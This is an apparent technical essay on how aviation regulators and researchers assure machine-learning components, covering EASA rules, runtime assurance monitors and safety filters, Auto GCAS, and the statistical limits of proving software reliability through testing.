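The configuration that failed the last test used a processor instruction that combines a multiplication and an addition, which changed the rounding. When the team turned that instruction off, the outputs matched.

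The team also had to show that no calculation inside the network could produce a number too large for the computer to store. The original design used functions with no upper limit, so the engineers replaced them with ones that cut values off at 0 and 1. They then used an automated method to prove that the intermediate results would stay within range. The proof is stronger evidence than a test because it covers every permitted input. It rules out overflow, but the network can still estimate the weight badly.

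The team also stored the network's weights separately from the program that uses them, so engineers can retrain the model without changing the program. They would still have to verify the new model, but could keep much of the software evidence.

The accuracy results are good, but they describe the average takeoff. SAE International and EUROCAE call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so the choice of threshold is very important. An estimator that was wrong by 30% of maximum weight on one takeoff in 100 and by 1% on the rest would have an average error of about 1.3%, comfortably within the limit. It could also meet the requirement on explained variation if the helicopters' weights varied enough. For a function that gives terrain warnings, the one large error might matter more than the accuracy of the other 99 estimates.

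Valot and colleagues planned two checks on the network's inputs in flight. The first is a set of rules that marks the estimate as invalid when the measurements fall outside the ODD. The second, which they left for future work, would detect out-of-distribution inputs, such as an unusual combination of measurements that are each within their normal range. This detector would itself be a machine-learning model, trained without labelled answers. The first issue of the industry standard would not cover it, because that issue applies only to models trained with labelled answers, such as the weight estimator.

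The work is a demonstration, and the team assumed that a safety assessment would require DAL C. It still gives a fairly clear idea of what the evidence would look like.

### The runway sign classifier

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a neural network that finds and reads airport signs. The design assurance level it requires depends on how its output is used. If the network only displays signs on a pilot's electronic flight bag, level D is enough. If it acts as a safety monitor, it needs level C. If an autonomous aircraft uses it to avoid entering a runway by mistake, it may need level B or A.

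The researchers had already shown how the flight bag version could meet the objectives for level D. For the level C version, they combined machine-learning assurance with protection in the design of the surrounding system, so even at this middling level of criticality they did not rely only on evidence about a single network. Neither the study nor the first issue of the industry standard covers the autonomous version, although it would probably benefit most from common rules.

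### Where EASA expects protection in flight

EASA does not assume that learning assurance will remove all risk. Its concept paper has a separate chapter on AI safety risk mitigation, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency expects additional safety measures where engineers cannot fully understand a model's internal logic. Engineers probably cannot fully understand the internal logic of most large neural networks.

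A pilot with enough time and information to check a suggestion may be a sufficient extra measure, without an output limit. This is one reason EASA also asks for operational explainability, which means giving users the information they need when they need it. A pilot has time to consider an explanation when choosing a cruising altitude, but little time to read one when 50 feet above the runway.

EASA also wants systems to record data so manufacturers can monitor safety in service and investigators can reconstruct accidents. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they would detect falling performance and changes in the incoming data. Such monitoring helps later flights more than the flight on which a problem first appears.

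EASA has been exploring runtime monitors as an acceptable means of compliance for protection during flight. They become more important at Level 3, advanced automation, where a person may be far away or not involved. EASA's latest draft covers such systems. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay about the draft, says EASA proposes two replacements for constant human supervision. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person. Delegated oversight is close to runtime assurance, and EASA would require it in addition to the evidence about the model.

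The essay also describes a possible change to EASA's strict policy on assurance levels, under which EASA could lower the required level by one step if an AI system makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures. A manufacturer would qualify by showing that the system prevents more harm than it causes. Adding a monitor might help the manufacturer show this, but the essay does not describe a monitor as grounds for a reduction.

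### The state of the rules

European rulemaking now has to follow the EU AI Act as well as aviation law. The Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and its Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation safety law to align the two. EASA responded in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which is a draft that EASA publishes for comment before changing its rules.

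| Text | Published | Scope | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Non-binding guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | General standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Comments closed in March; in September EASA had yet to respond |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Comments closed on 12 August |
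| Second regulatory proposal | Not yet published | Will apply the general standards to individual aviation domains | Planned |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Not yet published | Frozen models trained on labelled examples, up to DAL C | Draft, due 31 December |

Ryan reported the status of the two regulatory proposals in September at EASA's annual AI conference. The second proposal matters most to aircraft manufacturers because the first does not settle how the general standards will apply to an aircraft design.

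The industry standard has taken longer than hoped. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. EUROCAE plans to follow the standard with supporting information and worked examples in mid-2027. EASA had already worried that the standard might arrive too late to support its AI Act rules.

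For a while, EASA's guidance will also cover techniques for which industry has no agreed method of compliance. In June, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. The working group does not expect to finish its analysis of reinforcement learning until mid-2027.

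It is unclear how many machine-learning components EASA has approved. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. The agency's September paper describes its guidance, research and rulemaking but mentions no approved airborne product. This omission is weak evidence that there are none, since the paper is mainly about policy.

### An argument instead of a process

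The W-shaped process tells a manufacturer which activities to carry out and what each should produce. Under the Overarching Properties, the manufacturer instead writes separate arguments for intent, correctness and innocuity, and chooses the evidence for each argument's premises. Much of that evidence could come from the same tests and data records.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a hypothetical system that keeps an airplane on the runway centreline after touchdown. The paper assumes level A because a steering failure during landing could be catastrophic.

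The design has cameras on the nose and both wings. Each camera sends its images through a filter that rejects unusual ones, then to a small neural network that estimates the airplane's heading and its sideways distance from the centreline. The flight management computer combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

For the network, the team used a public model and data from a flight simulator. The images showed one type of airplane on one runway, from a camera on the right wing, and the model's creators had shrunk each image to 8 by 16 pixels. They trained the network on 179,327 images from mornings, afternoons, nights and overcast days. On the test images, its squared-error score (lower is better) was between 2.7 and 3.7 for the three daytime conditions but 15.7 at night. The four scores average about 6.4, so the network would meet a requirement that limited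 the average to 7, even though its night score was more than twice that limit. The manufacturer therefore also needs requirements for separate parts of the ODD.

The intent argument covers the development data as well as the requirements and must show that the data suit the expected conditions. For correctness, Paul and colleagues want separate data for development and for the final checks, so that neither activity influences the other.

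The team could not write requirements for individual weights, so it wrote one for the training data, which must include every known natural variation in the input that could affect the output. This is a sensible response to the missing traceability, but it leaves a large gap because it doesn't cover variations nobody has identified. The study's sample requirements also set no maximum error, which a real project would need.

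### Why innocuity is hardest to show

Innocuity is the absence of harmful side effects. With ordinary software, an auditor can look for these effects in code that traces back to no requirement, and ask what that code does or have it removed. In a network, engineers cannot pick out the weights that find the centreline and check the rest for side effects, because the same weights contribute to good and bad outputs.

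A second difficulty is that a network can give a harmful output even when nothing has broken. It may misjudge the distance when an ordinary image differs a little from its training images. Engineers expect occasional errors like this from any learned model. Paul and colleagues therefore count any behaviour of the network as a failure if it could contribute to a failure of the larger system. The manufacturer must list these failures and show that a requirement deals with each one.

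The argument is complete only if the list is, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a list includes every possible failure of a system operating in the real world.

Even a failure on the list may be impossible to fix inside the component. The network has only the current image and its training, so it has no independent way to detect that its answer is wrong. The team therefore put part of the protection in the flight management computer. If all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the computer must report that it cannot determine the airplane's position. Paul and colleagues describe their method as mainly a design-time technique, but at level A their innocuity argument depends on a check that runs during the landing.

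They present this check as a simple illustration, and it would need more work. Networks trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. If a strip of pale concrete caused the same error in two of them, the three outputs would not all differ, and the computer would announce nothing. An announcement also does not steer the airplane, so one version of the design, which has no human supervisor, would need another function to keep the airplane on the runway.

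The filters stop the networks from acting on unfamiliar images, but if all three filters reject their images at once, the system has no steering information. The study's hazard assessment also rates that as catastrophic. Paul and colleagues leave open how to define an unusual image precisely enough to build a good filter, how to calculate a network's probability of failure, and how to detect its failures reliably in flight.

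## The case for limiting outputs in flight

A manufacturer may be able to show that a neural network's failures cannot take the airplane outside safe limits, even if it cannot calculate how often the network will fail. With runtime assurance, the safety argument therefore depends mainly on the monitor and the backup function, whose tasks are much easier than the network's. The network in the runway camera has to find a runway in rain, at dusk, and at airports that are not in its training images, while the monitor only has to compare the airplane's position with a corridor on a chart.

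Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) add in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a more complex network does not make the monitor harder to verify. Engineers can also retrain the network without verifying the monitor again.

### How much work it saves

In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a study jointly funded by NASA and the FAA, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the saving from runtime assurance. They planned the flight control software for a hypothetical electric air taxi twice, once by the conventional method and once with runtime assurance. In the second version, the advanced software that landed the aircraft automatically had a low development assurance level (DAL), while a simpler control mode, the monitor and the switch between the two modes had a high one.

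The conventional plan needed 880 software assurance activities and the runtime assurance plan needed 848, a reduction of less than 4%. The team expected a much larger reduction, perhaps sevenfold, when the manufacturer later updated the landing software, because the high-DAL parts would stay the same. They also concluded that working out the boundaries for the monitor to enforce would take substantial effort, which they did not measure. That effort could easily outweigh the 32 activities avoided, so the economic case seems to depend on frequent updates.

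The air taxi's backup could also be a simpler control mode, because a highly trained pilot would take on more of the flying after the switch. An aircraft with a novice or nobody on board would need a more capable backup, which would be harder to verify.

Peterson and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the FAA's question about why a trustworthy backup is not the main system. FAA guidance for small airplanes describes an electronic brake system that does not meet all the requirements, but that pilots use most of the time because it performs better than the mechanical brakes. The mechanical brakes, which do meet the requirements, are the backup in daily use but count as the primary system for certification.

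### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Sha's 1998 paper with Seto, Krogh and Chutinan presented it as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system was running. The new controller runs the system while a verified safety controller stands by, and a decision module switches to the safety controller if the new one is about to cause harm. The design does not depend on how the new controller works, so engineers can apply it to a neural network as readily as to a program with undiscovered bugs.

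Researchers still build on Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer as the safeguard during operation for drones and vehicles that use large general-purpose models.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the idea into an aviation standard, F3269. The 2017 version covered unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. The November 2021 version covers aircraft systems more generally, and Hobbs and colleagues say that it also allows for designs that filter commands without switching controllers.

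### The parts of a design

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA, divides runtime assurance into four functions. For the runway camera, these functions might work as follows.

| Part | What enters | What leaves | What it must guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Satellite position, speed, stored chart | Checked data | The monitor and backup each receive valid data, and the right data |
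| Monitor | Checked data, and possibly the network's inputs or outputs | A signal that the network is safe to use or is not | It detects danger early enough for the backup to prevent it |
| Switching logic | The monitor's signal, the network's command, the backup's command | One command to the autopilot | Exactly one function is in control, and the handover does not upset the airplane |
| Backup function | Checked data | A safe command, ready whenever needed | It keeps the airplane safe from any state in which the monitor might trip |

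Input checks can be quite simple. If the satellite position jumps two kilometres in a tenth of a second, the reading is wrong. Deciding what should happen next is harder. Without a position, the monitor cannot check whether the network is steering safely, and the backup may need the same position to fly its escape path. The designer may need a second source of position data, or a backup that can climb away without knowing its position.

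Hobbs and colleagues describe several kinds of monitor. The simplest compares the aircraft's state with a boundary that engineers calculated in advance. This needs little computing power in flight, but calculating the boundary can become intractable for a complicated aircraft. Another kind repeatedly simulates the recovery and trips when the simulated path comes too close to the limit. It works better in changing surroundings, but its predictions are less accurate for longer recoveries. A more conservative version simulates a range of possible paths to allow for wind and for errors in the aircraft model.

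The switching logic also has to determine when to return control to the network. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the network may steer toward the ground again, and the aircraft could alternate between diving and recovering. Designers can instead keep the backup in control until the aircraft reaches a particular condition or a person assesses the problem.

The backup's escape path should end in a condition that the aircraft can maintain. A helicopter can land or hover, but an airplane cannot stop in the air, so its backup might fly it in a circle clear of terrain. Fuel limits how long either can hover or circle. In one variation, the backup does not need to be fully trusted, because the aircraft uses only escape paths that a trusted check has found safe. If the backup fails to produce a new safe path, the aircraft follows the last one that passed the check. Even a neural network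 could serve as the backup in this design, though the safety claim then depends more heavily on the check and the model of the aircraft.

### A minimum-height limit

If an aircraft must stay at least 100 metres above the ground, the monitor has to trip before the aircraft descends to 100 metres, because the aircraft will keep losing height while it levels off.

Let v be the rate of descent, t the delay before the recovery takes effect, and a the upward acceleration during the pull-up. The aircraft loses vt metres during the delay. The pull-up then takes v/a seconds to stop the descent, at an average descent rate of v/2, so the aircraft loses another v²/(2a) metres. The total is

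$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a one-second delay and a pull-up of 5 m/s², an aircraft descending at 20 m/s loses 20 + 40 = 60 metres before it levels off. At 40 m/s it loses 40 + 160 = 200 metres. To keep the aircraft from dropping below 100 metres, the monitor must therefore trip at 160 metres in the first case and 300 metres in the second. Doubling the rate of descent more than triples the height lost, because the loss during the pull-up grows with the square of that rate.

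Engineers distinguish between states that break a limit and states from which the aircraft can no longer avoid breaking it. An aircraft at 150 metres has not broken a 100-metre minimum altitude limit, but it will if it is descending at 40 m/s. A state is in the safe set only if the aircraft's controls can keep it within the limit from then on.

The designer does not know the delay or the acceleration exactly. A computer may respond slowly, and a heavily loaded aircraft may pull up less sharply. More cautious assumptions produce larger margins:

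| Delay | Pull-up | Height lost from 20 m/s | Height lost from 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 m/s² | 60 m | 200 m |
| 2 s | 5 m/s² | 80 m | 240 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 70 m | 240 m |
| 2 s | 4 m/s² | 90 m | 280 m |

More cautious assumptions leave the aircraft less usable airspace. Suppose air traffic rules also keep this aircraft below 400 metres. Under the first set of assumptions, it can descend at 40 m/s anywhere between 400 and 300 metres, a band 100 metres deep. Under the last set, the monitor trips at 380 metres, so the band is only 20 metres deep. A designer who used a single tripping height for every rate of descent would have to set it for the fastest, which would rule out slower descents in a lot of airspace where they are safe.

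The monitor in this example needs only a height, a rate of descent and some arithmetic, however complicated the function that flies the aircraft is. But the safety claim now depends on the values of t and a, so the engineers need evidence for both. The runway camera needs a different limit, because a fixed minimum height would prevent the aircraft from landing.

### Switching or filtering

A Simplex design uses either the main function's command or the backup's. Hobbs and colleagues also describe active set invariance filtering, in which a filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible. Let x be the aircraft's state, U the set of commands it can carry out, and h(x) the remaining safety margin, which is zero at the edge of the safe set. A common form of the filter chooses

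$$u_{\text{act}} = \underset{u \in U}{\arg\min}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) + k\,h(x) \ge 0$$

u_des is the network's command, u_act is the command that reaches the aircraft, and k is a positive number that the designer picks. The condition on the right limits how fast the margin can shrink, in proportion to how much of it remains. When the margin reaches zero, it cannot shrink at all. If the network's command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged. Engineers also have to show that at least one available command satisfies the condition from every state in the safe set, because otherwise the filter could have no safe command to send.

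The minimum-height example shows how this differs from switching. Ignore the delay, and let z be the height above the limit. The margin while descending is then z − v²/(2a), and some algebra turns the filter's condition into a minimum upward acceleration:

$$u \ge a\left(1 - \frac{k\,h}{v}\right)$$

If an aircraft is descending at 20 m/s, with a maximum pull-up of 5 m/s² and k = 0.5 per second, the filter stops the network from steepening the descent at 80 metres above the limit. If the aircraft is still descending at 20 m/s at 60 metres, the filter requires a pull-up of at least 2.5 m/s², and at 40 metres it requires the full 5 m/s². A switching design with the same maximum pull-up would do nothing until 40 metres, then apply all of it at once.

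The filter acts earlier and more gently than a switch. A larger k makes it act later and more sharply, more like a switch. Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt switching can wear out moving parts and alarm passengers, while filtering takes more computing and adds complexity. The filter also needs a model of the aircraft accurate enough to predict how each command will change the margin.

A filter can also leave a faulty network in control for longer. If the runway network kept steering toward a taxiway, a filter might hold the airplane at the edge of the permitted corridor all the way down, whereas a switching design could abandon the approach. A designer could add a rule that hands control to a backup when the filter has made large corrections for several seconds.

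### Ground collision avoidance in service

The best evidence that an output limit can work in a fast aircraft comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It protects fighter pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground when they are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. F-16s had 34 such accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to an Air Force release carried by DefenceTalk. These accidents account for 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

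The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System uses satellite navigation, a digital map of the terrain and a model of the aircraft's performance to predict the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It entered service on F-16s in late 2014.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. Around the third call, the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

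Lockheed Martin helped develop Auto GCAS, and its page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ only because they were last updated at different times, but people also disagree about what qualifies as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin counted only one of three F-22 incidents as a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. Israel plans to install the system on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

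The designers of the collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third among their priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. That order helped persuade pilots to accept the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still work. Pilots can also select smaller safety buffers for low flying, which provide less protection.

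This is good evidence for the central claim of runtime assurance. The system does not need to detect the cause of the dive. It can save an unconscious pilot and a distracted one in the same way, and could presumably recover an aircraft that a neural network had put into the same dive.

The Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is weaker evidence about machine learning as a whole, because the main controller was a trained human. Pilots rarely steer toward a collision with the ground, and the student in Arizona woke up and helped with the recovery. A faulty network might approach the limit on every flight and repeat its mistake whenever it regained control. The hazard is also unusually easy to define, since the terrain is fixed and the Air Force has a map of it. A system that detects only terrain hazards would not detect that a network was smoothly lining the aircraft up with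 a taxiway.

The number of saves is also weak evidence of reliability. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal collisions of this kind, but a dozen saves are too few to confirm that figure. Even if the system had succeeded in 12 emergencies out of 12, one that worked only 80% of the time would have about a 7% chance of doing the same.

More direct evidence may come from F-16s that the Air Force has modified so AI agents can fly them. Stassis reported in July 2026 that piloted flights and autonomy tests had recently begun (*Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

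### What NASA recommends

Brat and Pai wrote their recommendations for NASA to inform the FAA and industry standards bodies. They regard Auto GCAS as a successful example of runtime assurance, but they require the monitor and backup to have a level of assurance that matches the worst accident they are meant to prevent. For a runway camera whose errors could destroy the airplane, that would probably mean level A.

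They recommend that the monitor and backup be independent of the main function, so that whatever disables it does not also disable them. A monitor that used the same camera as the runway network would not be independent, because fog could make both fail. The monitor and backup should also work in every foreseeable condition in which the main function operates, and engineers should check that the conditions they assumed match the real ones. The backup must be safe to use from any state in which the monitor might activate it.

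Other recommendations are familiar from ordinary software development. Engineers should be able to trace the monitor's code to its requirements and back, and the safety assessment should cover hazards the monitor itself introduces. An output limit therefore needs much the same development assurance as any other critical function.

Brat and Pai allow more false alarms where safety is more critical, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson from the F-16. The two positions are compatible because a neural network, unlike a fighter pilot, cannot turn off a monitor that raises too many false alarms. But the designer of the runway camera would have to accept more abandoned landings. A large part of the dispute about output limits is over how often monitors make mistakes and how much those mistakes matter.

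Brat and Pai's most important principle is that runtime assurance "does not replace or eliminate" the duty to assure the function it monitors. They see this as a notable difference from ASTM F3269, which promotes runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through traditional development assurance. The ASTM standard also tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed function. Brat and Pai reply that it takes the usual assurance objectives to show whether a function is badly designed.

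They also argue that safety is a property of the whole system. A network and a monitor may each behave as expected and still interact badly, for instance by passing control back and forth close to the ground. Work on the network gives the system a second layer of protection against such problems. Hobbs and colleagues, who are more enthusiastic about runtime assurance, likewise say it should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace that confidence.

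This leaves open how much assurance the network needs. Brat and Pai say that the runtime assurance system cannot have a lower assurance level than the function it monitors, so the network could have a lower DAL than its monitor, as the landing software did in the air taxi study. Their principle still requires some assurance for the network.

### A neural controller under military rules

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines how a neural network with a safety filter might satisfy the US military's airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C. The handbook assumes that engineers can verify a controller directly against the vehicle it controls, which is impractical for a complex network. The team looked for places where evidence about the filter could replace evidence about the network.

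The team searched sections 14 and 15 of the handbook for criteria that the usual methods could not easily satisfy, and found two. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software could contribute to hazards. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify all the functions of the computing system. For these, the team wrote an assurance argument, a structured set of claims, each supported by evidence or further claims.

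The main argument is that every command from the network passes through a filter that only lets out commands that keep the vehicle within its safety constraints, so the vehicle stays within them even when the network gives an unsafe command. Most of the work is in showing that the filter only lets out such commands. Engineers must show that they have chosen the right constraints, derived the filter's conditions correctly and modelled the vehicle and its surroundings well enough. They must also show that the filter can satisfy all the constraints at once. If one constraint requires an aircraft to climb away from terrain and another requires it to descend below traffic, there may be no safe command to choose.

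The full argument requires 51 pieces of evidence, including mathematical proofs, simulations, expert reviews and checks on signal timing. Most of this evidence concerns the filter and the vehicle model rather than the learned component, as supporters of output limits hope, but 51 items is a long list for the part of the system that is supposed to be simple. A filter that solves an optimisation problem many times a second is also harder to verify than a monitor that compares two heights.

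Rowanhill and colleagues found no limitation in using the argument for criterion 15.2.3, but it only partly satisfies criterion 14.3.3, because the filter protects only against hazards that its constraints cover. For example, a filter that keeps an aircraft above a minimum height does not stop the network from flying in circles until the fuel runs out. The manufacturer would have to add a constraint for that hazard or find other evidence that the network will not cause it.

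The study used an abstract design, so it shows what evidence an applicant would need but doesn't produce that evidence for a real aircraft. The team also ran out of time to analyse other important parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6, which cover systems and control behaviour. Those sections could contain more criteria that are hard for a neural network to meet, and a safety filter might not help with all of them.

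## Whether testing can show that failures are rare enough

A manufacturer would have less need for a monitor or a filter if it could run a network long enough to show that the network almost never fails. The rarer the failures have to be, the longer this takes.

Suppose that a component fails at random, at a constant rate. If that rate were λ per hour, the chance of getting through T hours of testing without a failure would be e^(−λT). Engineers who see no failure in T hours can therefore claim that the true rate is below λ with confidence

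$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

For 95% confidence, λT has to be about 3, so the number of failure-free hours is 3 divided by the target rate.

| Target per flight hour | Failure class | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying continuously | 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Minor | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | Major | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
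| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Testing whether catastrophic failures are rare enough would take 3 billion hours, 50 times the 60 million hours that a fleet of 1,000 airplanes might fly in its lifetime.

Testing is much more useful where failures are less severe. An airline could carry a new component on 100 airplanes with its output disconnected. If each airplane flew ten hours a day, the airline would collect 300,000 hours of data in 300 days. That would be expensive but possible, and it would be enough for a function whose failure is classed as major.

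These figures assume that the component doesn't fail or change during testing. If it fails once and the engineers don't change it, the 3 billion hours become 4.7 billion. If they fix it, they have a new component and the count starts again. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if the software version is the same. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so hours flown with the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

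### The argument about ordinary software

Two papers made the same argument about ordinary software in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

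Butler and Finelli also considered shortcuts. One possible shortcut relies on the fact that a program fails less often as programmers remove its bugs, so testers might be able to extrapolate from the trend. Butler and Finelli fitted trends to six experimental programs and calculated how long the last bug that had to be removed would take to appear, which was about 45,000 years for the best program.

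Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and combine their outputs by majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, a system that runs once a second fails roughly once in 100 million hours. Without independence, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Testers cannot establish independence at this level without watching for joint failures, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than independence would predict. For the same reason, independence should not be assumed among the three networks in the runway alignment system, or between a network and its monitor when their error rates are multiplied.

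Butler and Finelli called the result a "terrible bind". Either regulators relax the targets, or they give up on confirming them by experiment.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same place by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer starts with no opinion, and the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

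$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a thousand hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another thousand without one. To claim a typical life of a million hours after testing for a thousand, an observer would need to have been almost certain of it before the test began. The paper also cites data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testers would almost never encounter any particular one of these faults.

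One alternative is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be this reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which no safety-critical software could be assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reduction in risk.

Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but point out that the test equipment and the program that marks the answers then become the source of doubt. For a runway camera, marking is fairly easy because the runway's position in the simulation is known. But the engineers would be measuring how often the network fails on simulated pictures rather than real ones.

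### What development assurance adds

The established reply is that confidence in airborne software comes mostly from how engineers developed it. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, expressed this mathematically. Let p be the probability that a program has no fault that could cause the kind of failure in question, and q the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have such a fault. The probability that it completes n flights without failing is

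$$p + (1-p)(1-q)^n$$

This probability never falls below p, however large n becomes. If development assurance justifies 99% confidence that the program has no such fault, the program has at least a 99% chance of running without failure for the whole life of its fleet, and nobody has to test it for that long.

Flight experience can then add confidence despite the possibility of a fault. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the program has no faults, and it has completed 1,000 test flights. Even under the worst assumption about how often a faulty program would fail, it has about a 93% chance of completing the next 9,000. An observer with no prior opinion would put that chance at only 10%. Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators in effect build their confidence in stages. At first they need to be confident only about a small fleet for a few months, and those months then supply evidence about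 a larger fleet for longer. Each stage can bring total flight experience to roughly ten times what it was before.

All this depends on p, and specialists disagree about how well anyone can know it. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, defend the development process by citing its safety record. They reported that about 27,000 commercial jets were in service and that no passenger airliner had been lost because software written under DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements. In the accidents where software played a part, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, it implemented requirements that were unsafe. Daniels and Tudor both work for firms in this field, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, interpret the accident history the same way.

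Littlewood and Strigini were more skeptical in 1993. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the observer started with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 99% takes 98 successes in a row on similar products. Conventional avionics may well have such a record by now, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was still little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses supporting dependability claims often turn out to be wrong.

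### Whether the reply covers a network

Learned models have hardly any track record. If three had entered service and all had met their targets, the same formula would give a fourth an 80% chance of meeting its target, and only if the four were similar.

A more basic problem is that p may be close to zero. Engineers expect any useful network to get some images wrong, so it is not fault-free in the ordinary sense. If p is zero, the formula reduces to (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks as the number of flights grows. If q were one in a million, the network would have a 37% chance of completing a million flights without a failure and almost no chance of completing 10 million.

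A manufacturer could answer that only dangerous errors count. An estimate that is half a metre out hurts nobody, and perhaps the network never makes an error of 20 metres anywhere in its ODD. But the manufacturer needs a reason to believe this with 90% or 99% confidence. For ordinary software, much of that reason comes from understanding how the program works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "seldom feasible for learned behaviours". Their longer paper, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), makes the same judgement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, also concludes that operational testing alone cannot show extreme reliability, and that any other evidence would have to justify very strong beliefs in advance.

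Part of the reply still applies to neural networks. Ordinary software assurance covers the network's installation on the aircraft computer, and formal verification can rule out some dangerous outputs of small networks. But the claim that an image-reading network can find runways still rests mainly on measurement.

Networks are easier to measure than ordinary programs in one respect. Daniels and Tudor object to failure statistics for software partly because most programs keep data between runs. A program with a counter that overflows could pass 65,535 tests in a row and fail the next. The output of many frozen image networks depends only on the current image, so a random sample of images tests them more fairly than a series of runs tests many programs.

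### What a test set can show

Engineers can put a limit on a network's error rate without knowing anything about its internals. Let R be the true error rate, and R̂ the error rate on N test images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, states that

$$P\left(|R-\hat{R}|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

With 100,000 images, the right-hand side is 5% when ε is about 0.0043. If the network gets 2% of the test images wrong, engineers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is between about 1.6% and 2.4%.

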